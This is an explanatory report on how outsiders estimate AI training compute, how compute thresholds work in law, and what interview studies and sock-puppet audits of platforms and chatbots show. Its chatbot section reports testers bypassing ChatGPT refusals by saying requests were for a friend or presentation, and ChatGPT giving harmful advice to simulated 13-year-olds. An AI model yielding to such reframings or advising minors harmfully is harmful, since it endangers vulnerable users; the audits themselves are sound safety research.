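Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a share of their peak speed. It is well below 100% because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data. The table below shows two sets of guesses about the same imaginary training run.

| Input | Lower guess | Higher guess | Higher ÷ lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
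| Chips | 10,000 | 15,000 | 1.5 |
| Peak speed (operations per second) | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Time | 69 days | 100 days | 1.45 |
| Training compute | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 |

None of the inputs differs by more than a factor of two, but the totals differ by more than a factor of five because the ratios multiply. The peak speeds can differ even when the chip is identified correctly, because Nvidia's H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and outsiders often don't know which a lab used.

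Errors can cancel if one guess is too high and another too low. When an estimate comes from multiplying four guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5², or 2.25, if the errors are unrelated. If all four guesses are wrong in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5. Estimates for closed models are prone to this larger error because the guesses often depend on one another.

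Outsiders can guess a model's size from its price, its speed, its API outputs, or the memory of the chips that run it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* used chip memory to suggest that Claude Mythos might have 10 trillion parameters in total. Estimating training compute also requires knowing what share of them is active. Another commenter pointed out that the share was about one in eight for GPT-4 but about one in thirty for Kimi K2, a more recent Chinese model. If Mythos had 10 trillion parameters, 1.25 trillion would be active at the first ratio and about 330 billion at the second. With the same training text, the first ratio gives a compute estimate almost four times as high as the second.

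Company accounts don't narrow the range much. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a chip costs $2 an hour and achieves 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, and the quarter's spending could have paid for around 70 such runs. But the money also pays for serving customers and for experiments, so outsiders can infer little about any one model from the total.

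### Public estimates and Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic released information that allowed a rough check on these methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

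Vladimir Nesov, a forecaster who posts detailed compute estimates on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4.x models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov then revised the inputs in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, to work through what might have gone wrong. The first two rows of the table below are Nesov's, and the others follow from them by arithmetic.

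| Opus 4.x | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Compute, from 6ND | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from what it probably costs Anthropic to run. A large model on efficiently used chips can cost the same to run as a smaller model on less efficiently used ones. Nesov had assumed utilisation of 60–70% and now thought 40% more likely, which implied a smaller model. The number of training tokens was a multiple of the model's size, so the error in size counted twice. The earlier figure for active parameters was 1.44 times the new one, and 1.44 × 1.44 × 2 gives a fourfold difference in compute. Nesov also now suspected that Anthropic had trained in a 16-bit format, not the 8-bit format assumed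 earlier.

The new figure is still a guess, because Kaplan's statement covers "most" of the year's models and Nesov had to assume that some Opus models were among them. Nesov also thought Kaplan's statement was consistent with the larger Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10²⁶. Anthropic has the training records, so its statement is far better evidence than an outsider's estimate, but no outsider has been able to check it against them.

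Epoch AI publishes many of the estimates that other researchers rely on. It has projected that about ten notable models from all developers would exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2026, rising to more than 200 by 2030. Kaplan's statement concerns one company's models, so it doesn't refute that projection. But if estimates for existing closed models are too high, projections based on them may be too high as well. Epoch AI says that its 80% confidence intervals allow for uncertainty about hardware prices, the length of training runs and the distribution of compute between models, but it doesn't list a shared bias in past estimates. It also warns that its projection may be too low, because its data may miss models that are far behind the frontier or poorly documented.

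### The 10²⁶ threshold in law

An error of this size matters because several laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in US bills to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The paper describes these thresholds as operations per second, a common mistake. They count total operations, so a slow chip can reach them if it runs for long enough. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the main US figure, poses systemic risk.

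California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs. An estimate of the initial training run alone would therefore be lower than the legal total. Anthropic's figure seems to include this later training, since backslashN reports that an Anthropic researcher confirmed this on social media.

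Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model above the 10²⁶ threshold, according to the National Law Review. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page shows that a company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore fall under the law because of one large model. The reporting duty applies to frontier models, though, so on this wording it would not cover a Claude model below the threshold, however capable. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but another company in the same position could choose not to.

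Much of the earlier debate was about the risk that a fixed threshold would cover too many models as computing became cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Kaplan's statement suggests that a threshold can also cover too few of the models that matter. Better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Nesov guessed that methods new in 2026 had cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. If so, a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations could be trained with about 10²⁶, which is the legal threshold.

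The same point affects proposed international agreements to slow AI development by monitoring the largest chip clusters. backslashN worried that developers could soon train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, which Anthropic's statement doesn't settle. Supporters of compute thresholds had anticipated some of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that regulators should use compute as an initial filter, update the thresholds, and combine them with other measures.

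Outside researchers often can't tell whether the law covers a particular model. Nesov's earlier estimate put Opus 4.x at three times the threshold, and his revised estimate puts it below. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, they settle the question only when they are below 2.5 × 10²⁵ or above 4 × 10²⁶. Many of the models people argue about probably fall between those figures.

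SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The review criteria include whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, reproduced by Public.Law). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's general approach as letting companies disclose their own evidence while giving government bodies the power to check it.

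In November 2026 California published recommendations that would go further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. A verifier with access to a lab's training records could add up the operations directly instead of guessing the model's size from its price.

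## What interviews with practitioners add

Documents rarely show why a company left something out. Researchers can interview the people who wrote the documents and the people who had to make decisions with them, though even sincere people can be badly wrong about their own work.

### How an interview study works

Most of these studies use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of questions but can also ask follow-ups. Companies seldom let researchers observe their work, which is partly why *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) uses interviews. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) describe their procedure in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

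They invited 182 people to discuss whether AI would come to do AI research, and 25 agreed. Seven came through their published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees (snowball sampling). Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs and four others used to.

The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Severin Field read a consent script, then asked 14 core questions, from how AI might speed up research to what governments should do about it. Everyone heard the same definitions of terms such as "intelligence explosion", which made it less likely that people would use the same term to mean different things.

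Researchers then code the transcripts, which means attaching short labels to passages. If an engineer says, "Legal told us to take that number out," a coder might label this "legal review" and later group it with "fear of lawsuits" under the theme of legal risk. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), one author drew up the first list of codes, two others applied and refined it independently, and the whole team agreed on the final themes. For the charts, the team had the AI model Claude sort participants into categories. Field coded alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed.

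Some teams keep interviewing until they reach "theoretical saturation". In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of US public defenders, this was the point where new interviews added nuance but no longer changed the overall picture. Interviews with people who refused to take part might still have changed that picture.

### What a theme establishes

When several interviewees report the same view or experience, researchers learn that some people in the field share it, but little about how common it is. If three out of ten randomly chosen people reported a problem, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and interview studies hardly ever choose people at random.

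If no interviewee mentions a problem, that is also weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist. When a problem affects one vendor in ten, a random sample of nine vendors has only a 61% chance of including an affected one (1 − 0.9⁹), and a sample of 25 has a 93% chance. Even if the sample includes an affected vendor, the interview may not cover the problem.

Counts also depend on how researchers code the interviews, so the reasons participants gave are more useful than the totals. In the abstract of Field and colleagues' paper, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. In the main text, only ten of the 20 participants with a clear answer expected labs to keep such models internal, and six gave mixed answers. The abstract also lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but the results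 section reports it in six transcripts, compared with 18 for the worry that automated research would amplify other risks.

### The GovAI FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments founded in 2023, now has more than 600 member organisations. It uses its AI FactSheet to ask vendors 23 open questions, such as how a system works, what data it learned from and how well it performs. Vendors can write whatever they like in each box. The coalition keeps completed forms in a searchable public registry and, when it reviews them, mostly checks that nothing is missing.

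For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials, for 60 to 90 minutes each, about their experience with the form. They also used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, to score 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025. An answer got one point for little or no relevant information, two for some, and three for specifics. Two researchers scored the answers separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

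| Subject | Result across 39 forms |
| --- | --- |
| Intended use and limitations | 16 got the highest score |
| Training data | 22 got the lowest score, 10 the middle one, leaving 7 with the highest |
| Performance | 21 reported no results, and none got the highest score |

In one low-scoring answer on training data, the vendor said only that it had collected its datasets "with proprietary methods". The vendor of a chatbot for residents earned two points by explaining that it trained the chatbot on web pages its government customers had already published. Even two-point answers rarely made clear whose records the vendor had used or how it got them.

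On 18 of the 21 forms without performance results, the vendor mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no figure. (Elsewhere, the paper puts the number of lowest scores for evaluation at 22, not 21.) On other forms, the vendor gave a figure, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", but said almost nothing about the test. None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so outsiders could not repeat them. As with the completeness scores for system cards, a high score would have shown that a vendor wrote something specific, not that it was true.

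### Why vendors left so much out

Someone with only the forms might conclude that the vendors hadn't tested their products. The interviews suggest several other explanations.

Vendors worried that their answers could become public under US public-records laws, which let people request many of the documents that governments hold. One vendor said "everything's FOIAed", referring to the Freedom of Information Act, and feared that answers would go straight to competitors. Small firms without lawyers were particularly cautious. A vice-president of product also gave competition as a reason to leave out technical details, saying that the company's methods were "our edge" and didn't belong on the form.

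Vendors also used the form as advertising, since customers may first come across a product in the registry. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. This helps explain why a vendor answered the question about performance with a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time, which doesn't measure errors in the reports. Some officials wanted this kind of answer. A city finance specialist cared only about how the product solved the problem, not about the programming.

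Researchers could rarely learn the last explanation from the forms alone. Many vendors build on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and don't know what data it was trained on. Forcing these vendors to disclose more would not provide that information, because the model's developer has it.

The evidence for these explanations is limited. The paper's quotes from vendors about legal risk, competition and marketing come from three of the nine vendors. The comments about public records and eyeballs came from the same person, who runs a one-person company, and another remark about marketing came from a marketing lead. The paper doesn't link interviewees to forms, so it can't show which reason explains which vague answer. A vendor that had never tested its product would also have good reason to talk about trade secrets rather than admit it.

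Still, the interviews give more reason to think that some vendors have test results they don't publish, so a blank on the form is weaker evidence that a vendor did no testing, as with the hiring vendors' websites. One official described a vendor that answered as best it could because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. The researchers advise governments to treat the form as the start of a conversation and to test products separately.

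### From fairness teams to frontier labs

In an influential early study, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at ten companies. They then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how widely the themes from the interviews applied.

The interviews showed that product teams usually tried to improve their training data, whereas academic researchers had mostly treated the data as fixed and tried to correct the model. In the survey, 73% of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem said they had collected more training data. About half of the respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often found serious problems only after release. But the survey respondents were recruited through contacts and online communities, so the sample was larger but still not representative.

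Later studies varied the design. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) began with an anonymous survey and then interviewed ten of the respondents, so the interviewers could ask about earlier answers. In *WeAudit* (2025), practitioners who audit generative AI judged real reports from users who had tested such systems. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), four e-commerce practitioners attacked a model and explained what they were doing as they worked. Practitioners probably give more useful answers when discussing a specific report, because it is harder to fall back on a polished account of "our process", though the four in the e-commerce study are too few to represent their profession.

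Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and found that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. They used interviews with ten people from organisations that develop models to explain the decline. One, at a for-profit developer, said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies publish nothing about the environment because they don't want to look bad. The first person was describing their own organisation, while the second was talking about companies in general and may only have been giving an informed opinion.

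The same distinction applies to what lab staff told Field and colleagues. All the participants at frontier labs said their colleagues regularly discussed AI automating AI research, which they were in a position to know. Most also thought the path to such systems was fairly clear, while academics more often expected major obstacles. To explain this difference, participants suggested that lab staff had seen rapid progress up close, that believers were more likely to join labs, and that labs had financial reasons to exaggerate. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

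### Testing self-report against measurement

People who use AI at work often say how much time it saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested such beliefs for the evaluator METR.

The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. Between February and June 2025, the programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they used AI, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. At the end, the programmers estimated how much AI had affected their speed.

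The effect is the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus one. A negative number means AI saved time.

| | Effect of AI on time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers thought AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% time saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

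The measured times were also self-reported, because developers logged how long each task took, although they typically recorded their screens as well. So the trial compared two kinds of self-report. An interviewer will probably get better evidence by asking about something that happened, such as how long a task took, than by asking how much faster AI made the developer. Answering the second question requires a comparison with the same task done without AI, which nobody saw.

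The 19% slowdown is out of date. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thought the true time saving was probably larger, but called the data very weak evidence of its size. Some developers wouldn't join because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This had also happened in the first trial, where one participant described in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without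 AI.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the change in the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

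These results are a reason to ask whether the vendor that advertised a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time had timed the work or just asked its users. They are less relevant to the vendors' explanations for their vague answers, because someone who misjudges a time saving can still know that a lawyer vetoed a disclosure. The bigger risk with questions about motives is that people know the answer and don't give it.

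### Who agrees to talk

Most practitioners invited to an interview don't take part. Field and colleagues interviewed 14% of those they invited. For *We are not Future-ready* (2025), researchers contacted more than 150 AI developers through LinkedIn and interviewed 17 of them, then added eight more through personal contacts and referrals.

People who agree to be interviewed differ from those who decline, and researchers can sometimes guess how this affects the results. Holstein and colleagues thought their interviewees might be unusually motivated to deal with unfairness. If so, the obstacles those interviewees described probably stop less motivated teams as well. The vendors in the FactSheet study had joined a voluntary disclosure scheme, so vendors outside it may well be more secretive. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), based on 57 interviews, warns that its participants were probably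 more experienced and better connected than most people in AI. Job labels can also mislead. The "AI practitioners" in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* included students, who may know a lot about testing models but little about how a company decides what to publish.

Many of the people Holstein and colleagues contacted feared that their company's name would reach the press or that they would accidentally reveal a trade secret. Some distrusted researchers who had become known for criticising companies from outside. The team promised not to link findings to any person or company, to destroy the recordings after transcription, and to let interviewees review their quotes before publication. These promises persuade people to talk, but readers can't check an anonymous account, and an interviewee can withdraw the most revealing quote.

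Anonymity also doesn't release participants from confidentiality agreements. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that restrictive agreements may stop auditors from disclosing critical findings, and recommends that audit reports describe the contract terms. Interview studies could state how many participants had signed such agreements and which subjects they had to avoid. Field and colleagues included former lab staff and told participants that they were speaking for themselves, not necessarily for any organisation. Former staff may feel freer to talk, but they may still be bound by confidentiality agreements, and their knowledge becomes less current over time.

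Asking the employer for help can be slow and may let the employer choose who speaks. In the public defender study, managers often expressed support, but only one federal office arranged interviews. Contacting people directly avoids this but leaves them to judge what they can safely say. An evaluator working with a lab's consent, as METR did when it interviewed Anthropic staff, can negotiate access to people as well as documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes settling these access rights before a review begins, which would make it harder for a developer to restrict access once the evaluator finds something worrying.

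## Audits with simulated user accounts

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers record what a system shows to simulated users, so the results, unlike those of interviews, don't depend on anyone's memory or candour. Researchers developed the method mainly on social media, and campaign groups now use versions of it to test chatbots.

### Separating an effect from chance

Suppose researchers want to know whether a video app shows different videos to 15-year-olds and 25-year-olds. They could take these steps:

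1. Create pairs of new accounts in the same way, but make one account in each pair 15 years old and the other 25.
2. Run both accounts at the same time and from the same city, because popular videos change by the hour and from place to place.
3. Have both accounts behave identically, for example by watching 100 videos in full.
4. Run other pairs in which both accounts have the same age, to measure how much two feeds differ by chance.
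5. Conclude that age matters only if the mixed-age pairs differ more than the same-age pairs.

Suppose that in ten same-age pairs of accounts, an average of 40 of the 100 videos in one feed are missing from the other, with a range of 33 to 47. In a mixed-age pair, 55 are missing. Age might then explain about 15 of those 55 differences. But one mixed-age pair is weak evidence, because even if age had no effect, that pair would have a one-in-eleven chance (9%) of differing the most. With three mixed-age pairs, the chance that all three would differ more than every same-age pair would be 1 in 286 if age had no effect. Even then, the researchers would know only that the app responds to a user's birth date. To find out whether the younger account's feed was more harmful, they would have to classify the videos.

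Researchers can also vary the location and keep the user the same. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) simulated Kyrgyz children on YouTube because parents feared the site encouraged their children to speak Russian. The recommendations were similar in the mixed-language capital, Bishkek, and in a village where people rarely speak Russian, so YouTube did not seem to adapt to the local language. Accounts that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons were likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new accounts. When the team repeated the audit in Algeria, YouTube mostly recommended recitations from the Quran. The researchers couldn't interpret this result because they didn't know what Algerian families were worried about.

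### Repeating the TikTok audits

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to reproduce two earlier audits of TikTok's For You page, its feed of recommended videos. The code for the first audit, by Boeker and Urman (2022), lacked essential parts, and the link to the code for the second, by Vombatkere and colleagues (2024), didn't work. The reproduction took about nine person-months of work over five months.

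The new team collected its data in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the first audit. In the basic set-up, two accounts opened TikTok's website at the same time and scrolled through 250 videos, watching each one to the end or for two minutes, whichever was shorter. They did this in four sessions about a day apart. One account was the control, and the other differed from it in one respect: it appeared to be in another country, watched some videos for longer, liked some videos or followed some creators.

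| | Earlier audits | 2025 reproduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest influence on the feed | Following a creator | Watching videos for longer |
| Watching more than 75% of a video | Little extra effect | Strong effect when watched four times over |
| Similarity of two identical accounts' feeds | 35% | 10–11% |
| Videos matching the account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

The third row suggests that TikTok's recommendations had become much more varied. But elsewhere in the paper, Mosnar and colleagues report 25–38% similarity between identical US accounts. If those figures are the right baseline, little had changed since the earlier audit.

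The results also depended on how the team measured similarity. The strict measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of hashtags two videos share by the number of different hashtags they have in total, so two videos that share two out of ten hashtags score 20%. The looser measure counts two videos as completely similar if they share at least one hashtag. On the strict measure, feeds in different countries were mostly about a tenth as similar as feeds within the US. On the looser one, they were about 65% similar, compared with 80–90% within the US.

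A third measure used view counts, assuming that a personalised feed contains more niche videos. When accounts watched randomly chosen videos for longer, the average view count in their feeds fell by 2%, compared with 38% for the controls. On this measure, longer watching seemed to make the feed less personalised, which contradicts the study's main finding.

After the audit, the team used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of the accounts. The watch histories matched almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only on the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app did appear. Following may therefore have had less effect in 2025 because TikTok's recommender never received the follows, not because TikTok had changed how it treats them.

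TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team couldn't run the audit. This may have been because some of the proxy servers, which make an account appear to be in a chosen country, were not where their supplier had indicated.

Mosnar and colleagues concluded that findings from one-off audits often hold only in the short term. When they repeated some of their own tests, they found no significant differences, so the method was fairly repeatable over a few weeks. The change since the earlier audits is harder to interpret, because they also altered the hashtags, watch times and software. Some of these alterations corrected mistakes, such as accounts watching the videos they were meant to like for less time than the other videos. The earlier teams also didn't release the videos their accounts saw, so outsiders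 can't tell whether TikTok's algorithm changed or only its content.

### Accounts run by language models

A script that likes every video with a certain hashtag doesn't behave much like a person, so a platform may respond to it differently. In newer audits, a language model decides what each account does.

For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X from November 5 to 28, 2024, just after the US presidential election. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and a Pew Research Center survey that sorts Americans into nine political types, then assigned each persona to 80 accounts. For every post, GPT-4o read the persona and the post's text, then chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account browsed both X's algorithmic For You feed and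 its Following feed, which shows posts in reverse chronological order. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two before it.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Relative change in For You | Implied share of For You |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | 43.4% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | 18.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | 6.1% |
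| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | 18.5% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | 5.4% |

The averages don't show the large differences between users. Toxic posts were 80% more common in the For You feed than in the Following feed for left-leaning personas, but there was no significant difference for right-leaning personas.

The team also tested whether X responds to who a user seems to be. It divided each persona's 80 accounts into four groups of 20. One group kept the original profile, and each of the others had a different age, gender or location, while GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same. Across all personas, only two of 18 effects were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as expected by chance. The researchers treat this as exploratory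 evidence that X responds to the same signal differently for different kinds of user.

They argue that their method only requires accounts with the same persona to behave alike, and realistically enough for X to personalise their feeds, so GPT-4o doesn't have to imitate people accurately. If GPT-4o likes too many political posts, it does so in every group of 20, and comparing the groups cancels out the error. This is a good defence of the tests of age, gender and location, which produced the weakest results. It is a weaker defence of the figures in the table, because GPT-4o's habits could have influenced what X recommended. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that X may treat new accounts differently from established ones.

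*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 accounts to study whether TikTok leads users towards polarising subjects. Most accounts simulated a user who was interested in flat-earth theories, vaccines, climate change or US politics and took one side. Each account searched for videos on its subject and watched at least 25 that matched the simulated user's views. It then spent about an hour a day on the For You page for up to 15 days. GPT-4.1 used each video's description and a transcript of its audio to decide whether the account should watch, like and bookmark it, or skip it after a second or two.

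In one group of 32 accounts, the initial searches covered only the polarising subject, but the accounts also watched any cooking videos that TikTok recommended. The eight accounts for each subject saw very different numbers of videos about it:

- Climate change: 6
- Vaccines: up to 126
- Flat earth: 735
- US politics: 5,117

Cooking came to dominate the feeds for the first three subjects, but accounts interested in politics continued to see mostly political videos, mainly from their own side. Four further accounts watched political videos from both sides, and TikTok showed them mostly videos opposed to the right, slightly more so over time. Morosini and colleagues had found that X favoured right-leaning posts, but that was a different platform more than a year earlier. A test of four accounts in January 2026 is also too small to establish a lasting tendency.

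To make the accounts more realistic, Pecher and colleagues had them keep reacting to videos throughout the study. On 350 videos the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4.1 identified the subject correctly at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90% of the time. TikTok banned none of the accounts. But GPT-4.1 both controlled the accounts and classified the results, so if it misread a type of video, this would affect both what TikTok recommended and how the researchers counted those videos. The accounts also used TikTok's website, where likes had failed to register in the 2025 reproduction.

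### Posing as teenagers to test chatbots

For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, created ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one was interested in alcohol and drugs. The group sent 20 prompts from each account. It then repeated the tests 20 times through the API and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. When ChatGPT refused a request, the testers could easily get round it by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation.

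The 53% figure shows how ChatGPT's model responded to 60 prompts about severe harms, not how often teenagers receive dangerous advice. It also comes from the API, which may behave differently from the accounts registered to 13-year-olds. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, Associated Press reporters who separately reviewed more than three hours of the conversations found that ChatGPT typically gave warnings but then provided detailed plans.

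OpenAI responded that it was still working on improvements. It also announced reminders to take breaks and a less direct approach to questions about personal challenges. But according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a news article presented these changes as a response to wider criticism, not to the test.

A second test compared ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on August 18, 2026. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after (*ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

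| The response included | Before launch | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific type of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six responses, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is larger, but judging it requires knowing how much answers vary when testers send the same prompts twice in the same week. The institute acknowledges that it did not measure how often its reviewers agreed, and that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two periods.

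*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s during the period. OpenAI's data and the audit's result could both be right, because ChatGPT might show hotlines more often overall but less often in response to these 201 prompts. For example, it provided crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that the psychiatrists said didn't need them.

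The institute also tested whether ChatGPT alerts parents when a child is in danger. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and received no alerts. In the wider testing, they received four alerts, all for accounts on which they had discussed such subjects for weeks. The institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is.

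OpenAI replied that alerts start working about three hours after accounts are linked, and that much of the testing took place before then. That delay would also explain why old accounts produced alerts and new ones did not. The institute found that some of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours, so it kept its conclusion. Only those accounts can help distinguish the two explanations, so the evidence is weaker than "more than a dozen accounts" suggests.

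A test of ChatGPT's age detection had a similar problem. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and repeatedly said they were 13, but ChatGPT never switched them to the teenage version. OpenAI told Fried that its system can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age. The test therefore shows that a child can spend a week in the adult version, but not that the system would never detect the child.

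Results can also depend on how persistent the simulated teenager is. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations through 18 chatbot APIs. When the teenager objected to an answer, failure rates involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points for more than 80% of the chatbots, unless a system prompt told the chatbot about teenage users. A fixed list of single prompts would miss this. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a failure. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) argue that many child-safety tests treat a particular response, such as a refusal, as correct without evidence that it is.

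### Fake accounts and the law

The risk that fake accounts breach the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has fallen since Sandvig and colleagues raised it in 2014. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, and the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research. *Sandvig v. Barr* held that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. Morosini and colleagues overstate the ruling when they cite it as allowing researchers to violate platforms' terms, because a platform can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

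Fraud law is a separate risk. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) describes a planned study of online age checks in which participants would wear simple disguises and present various ID cards. The researchers designed it to avoid unauthorised access to any computer, but then found that anti-fraud laws were the greater obstacle. Federal wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain money or property through false statements sent electronically, and other laws cover false identity documents. The protections researchers have won under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act don't apply to these laws.

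Sock-puppet audits also involve deception, since the researchers give false names and ages. Xiao and colleagues reject the idea that researchers are safe simply because they don't intend to profit, even though a fake account that only records recommendations takes no money from anyone and so seems far from ordinary fraud.

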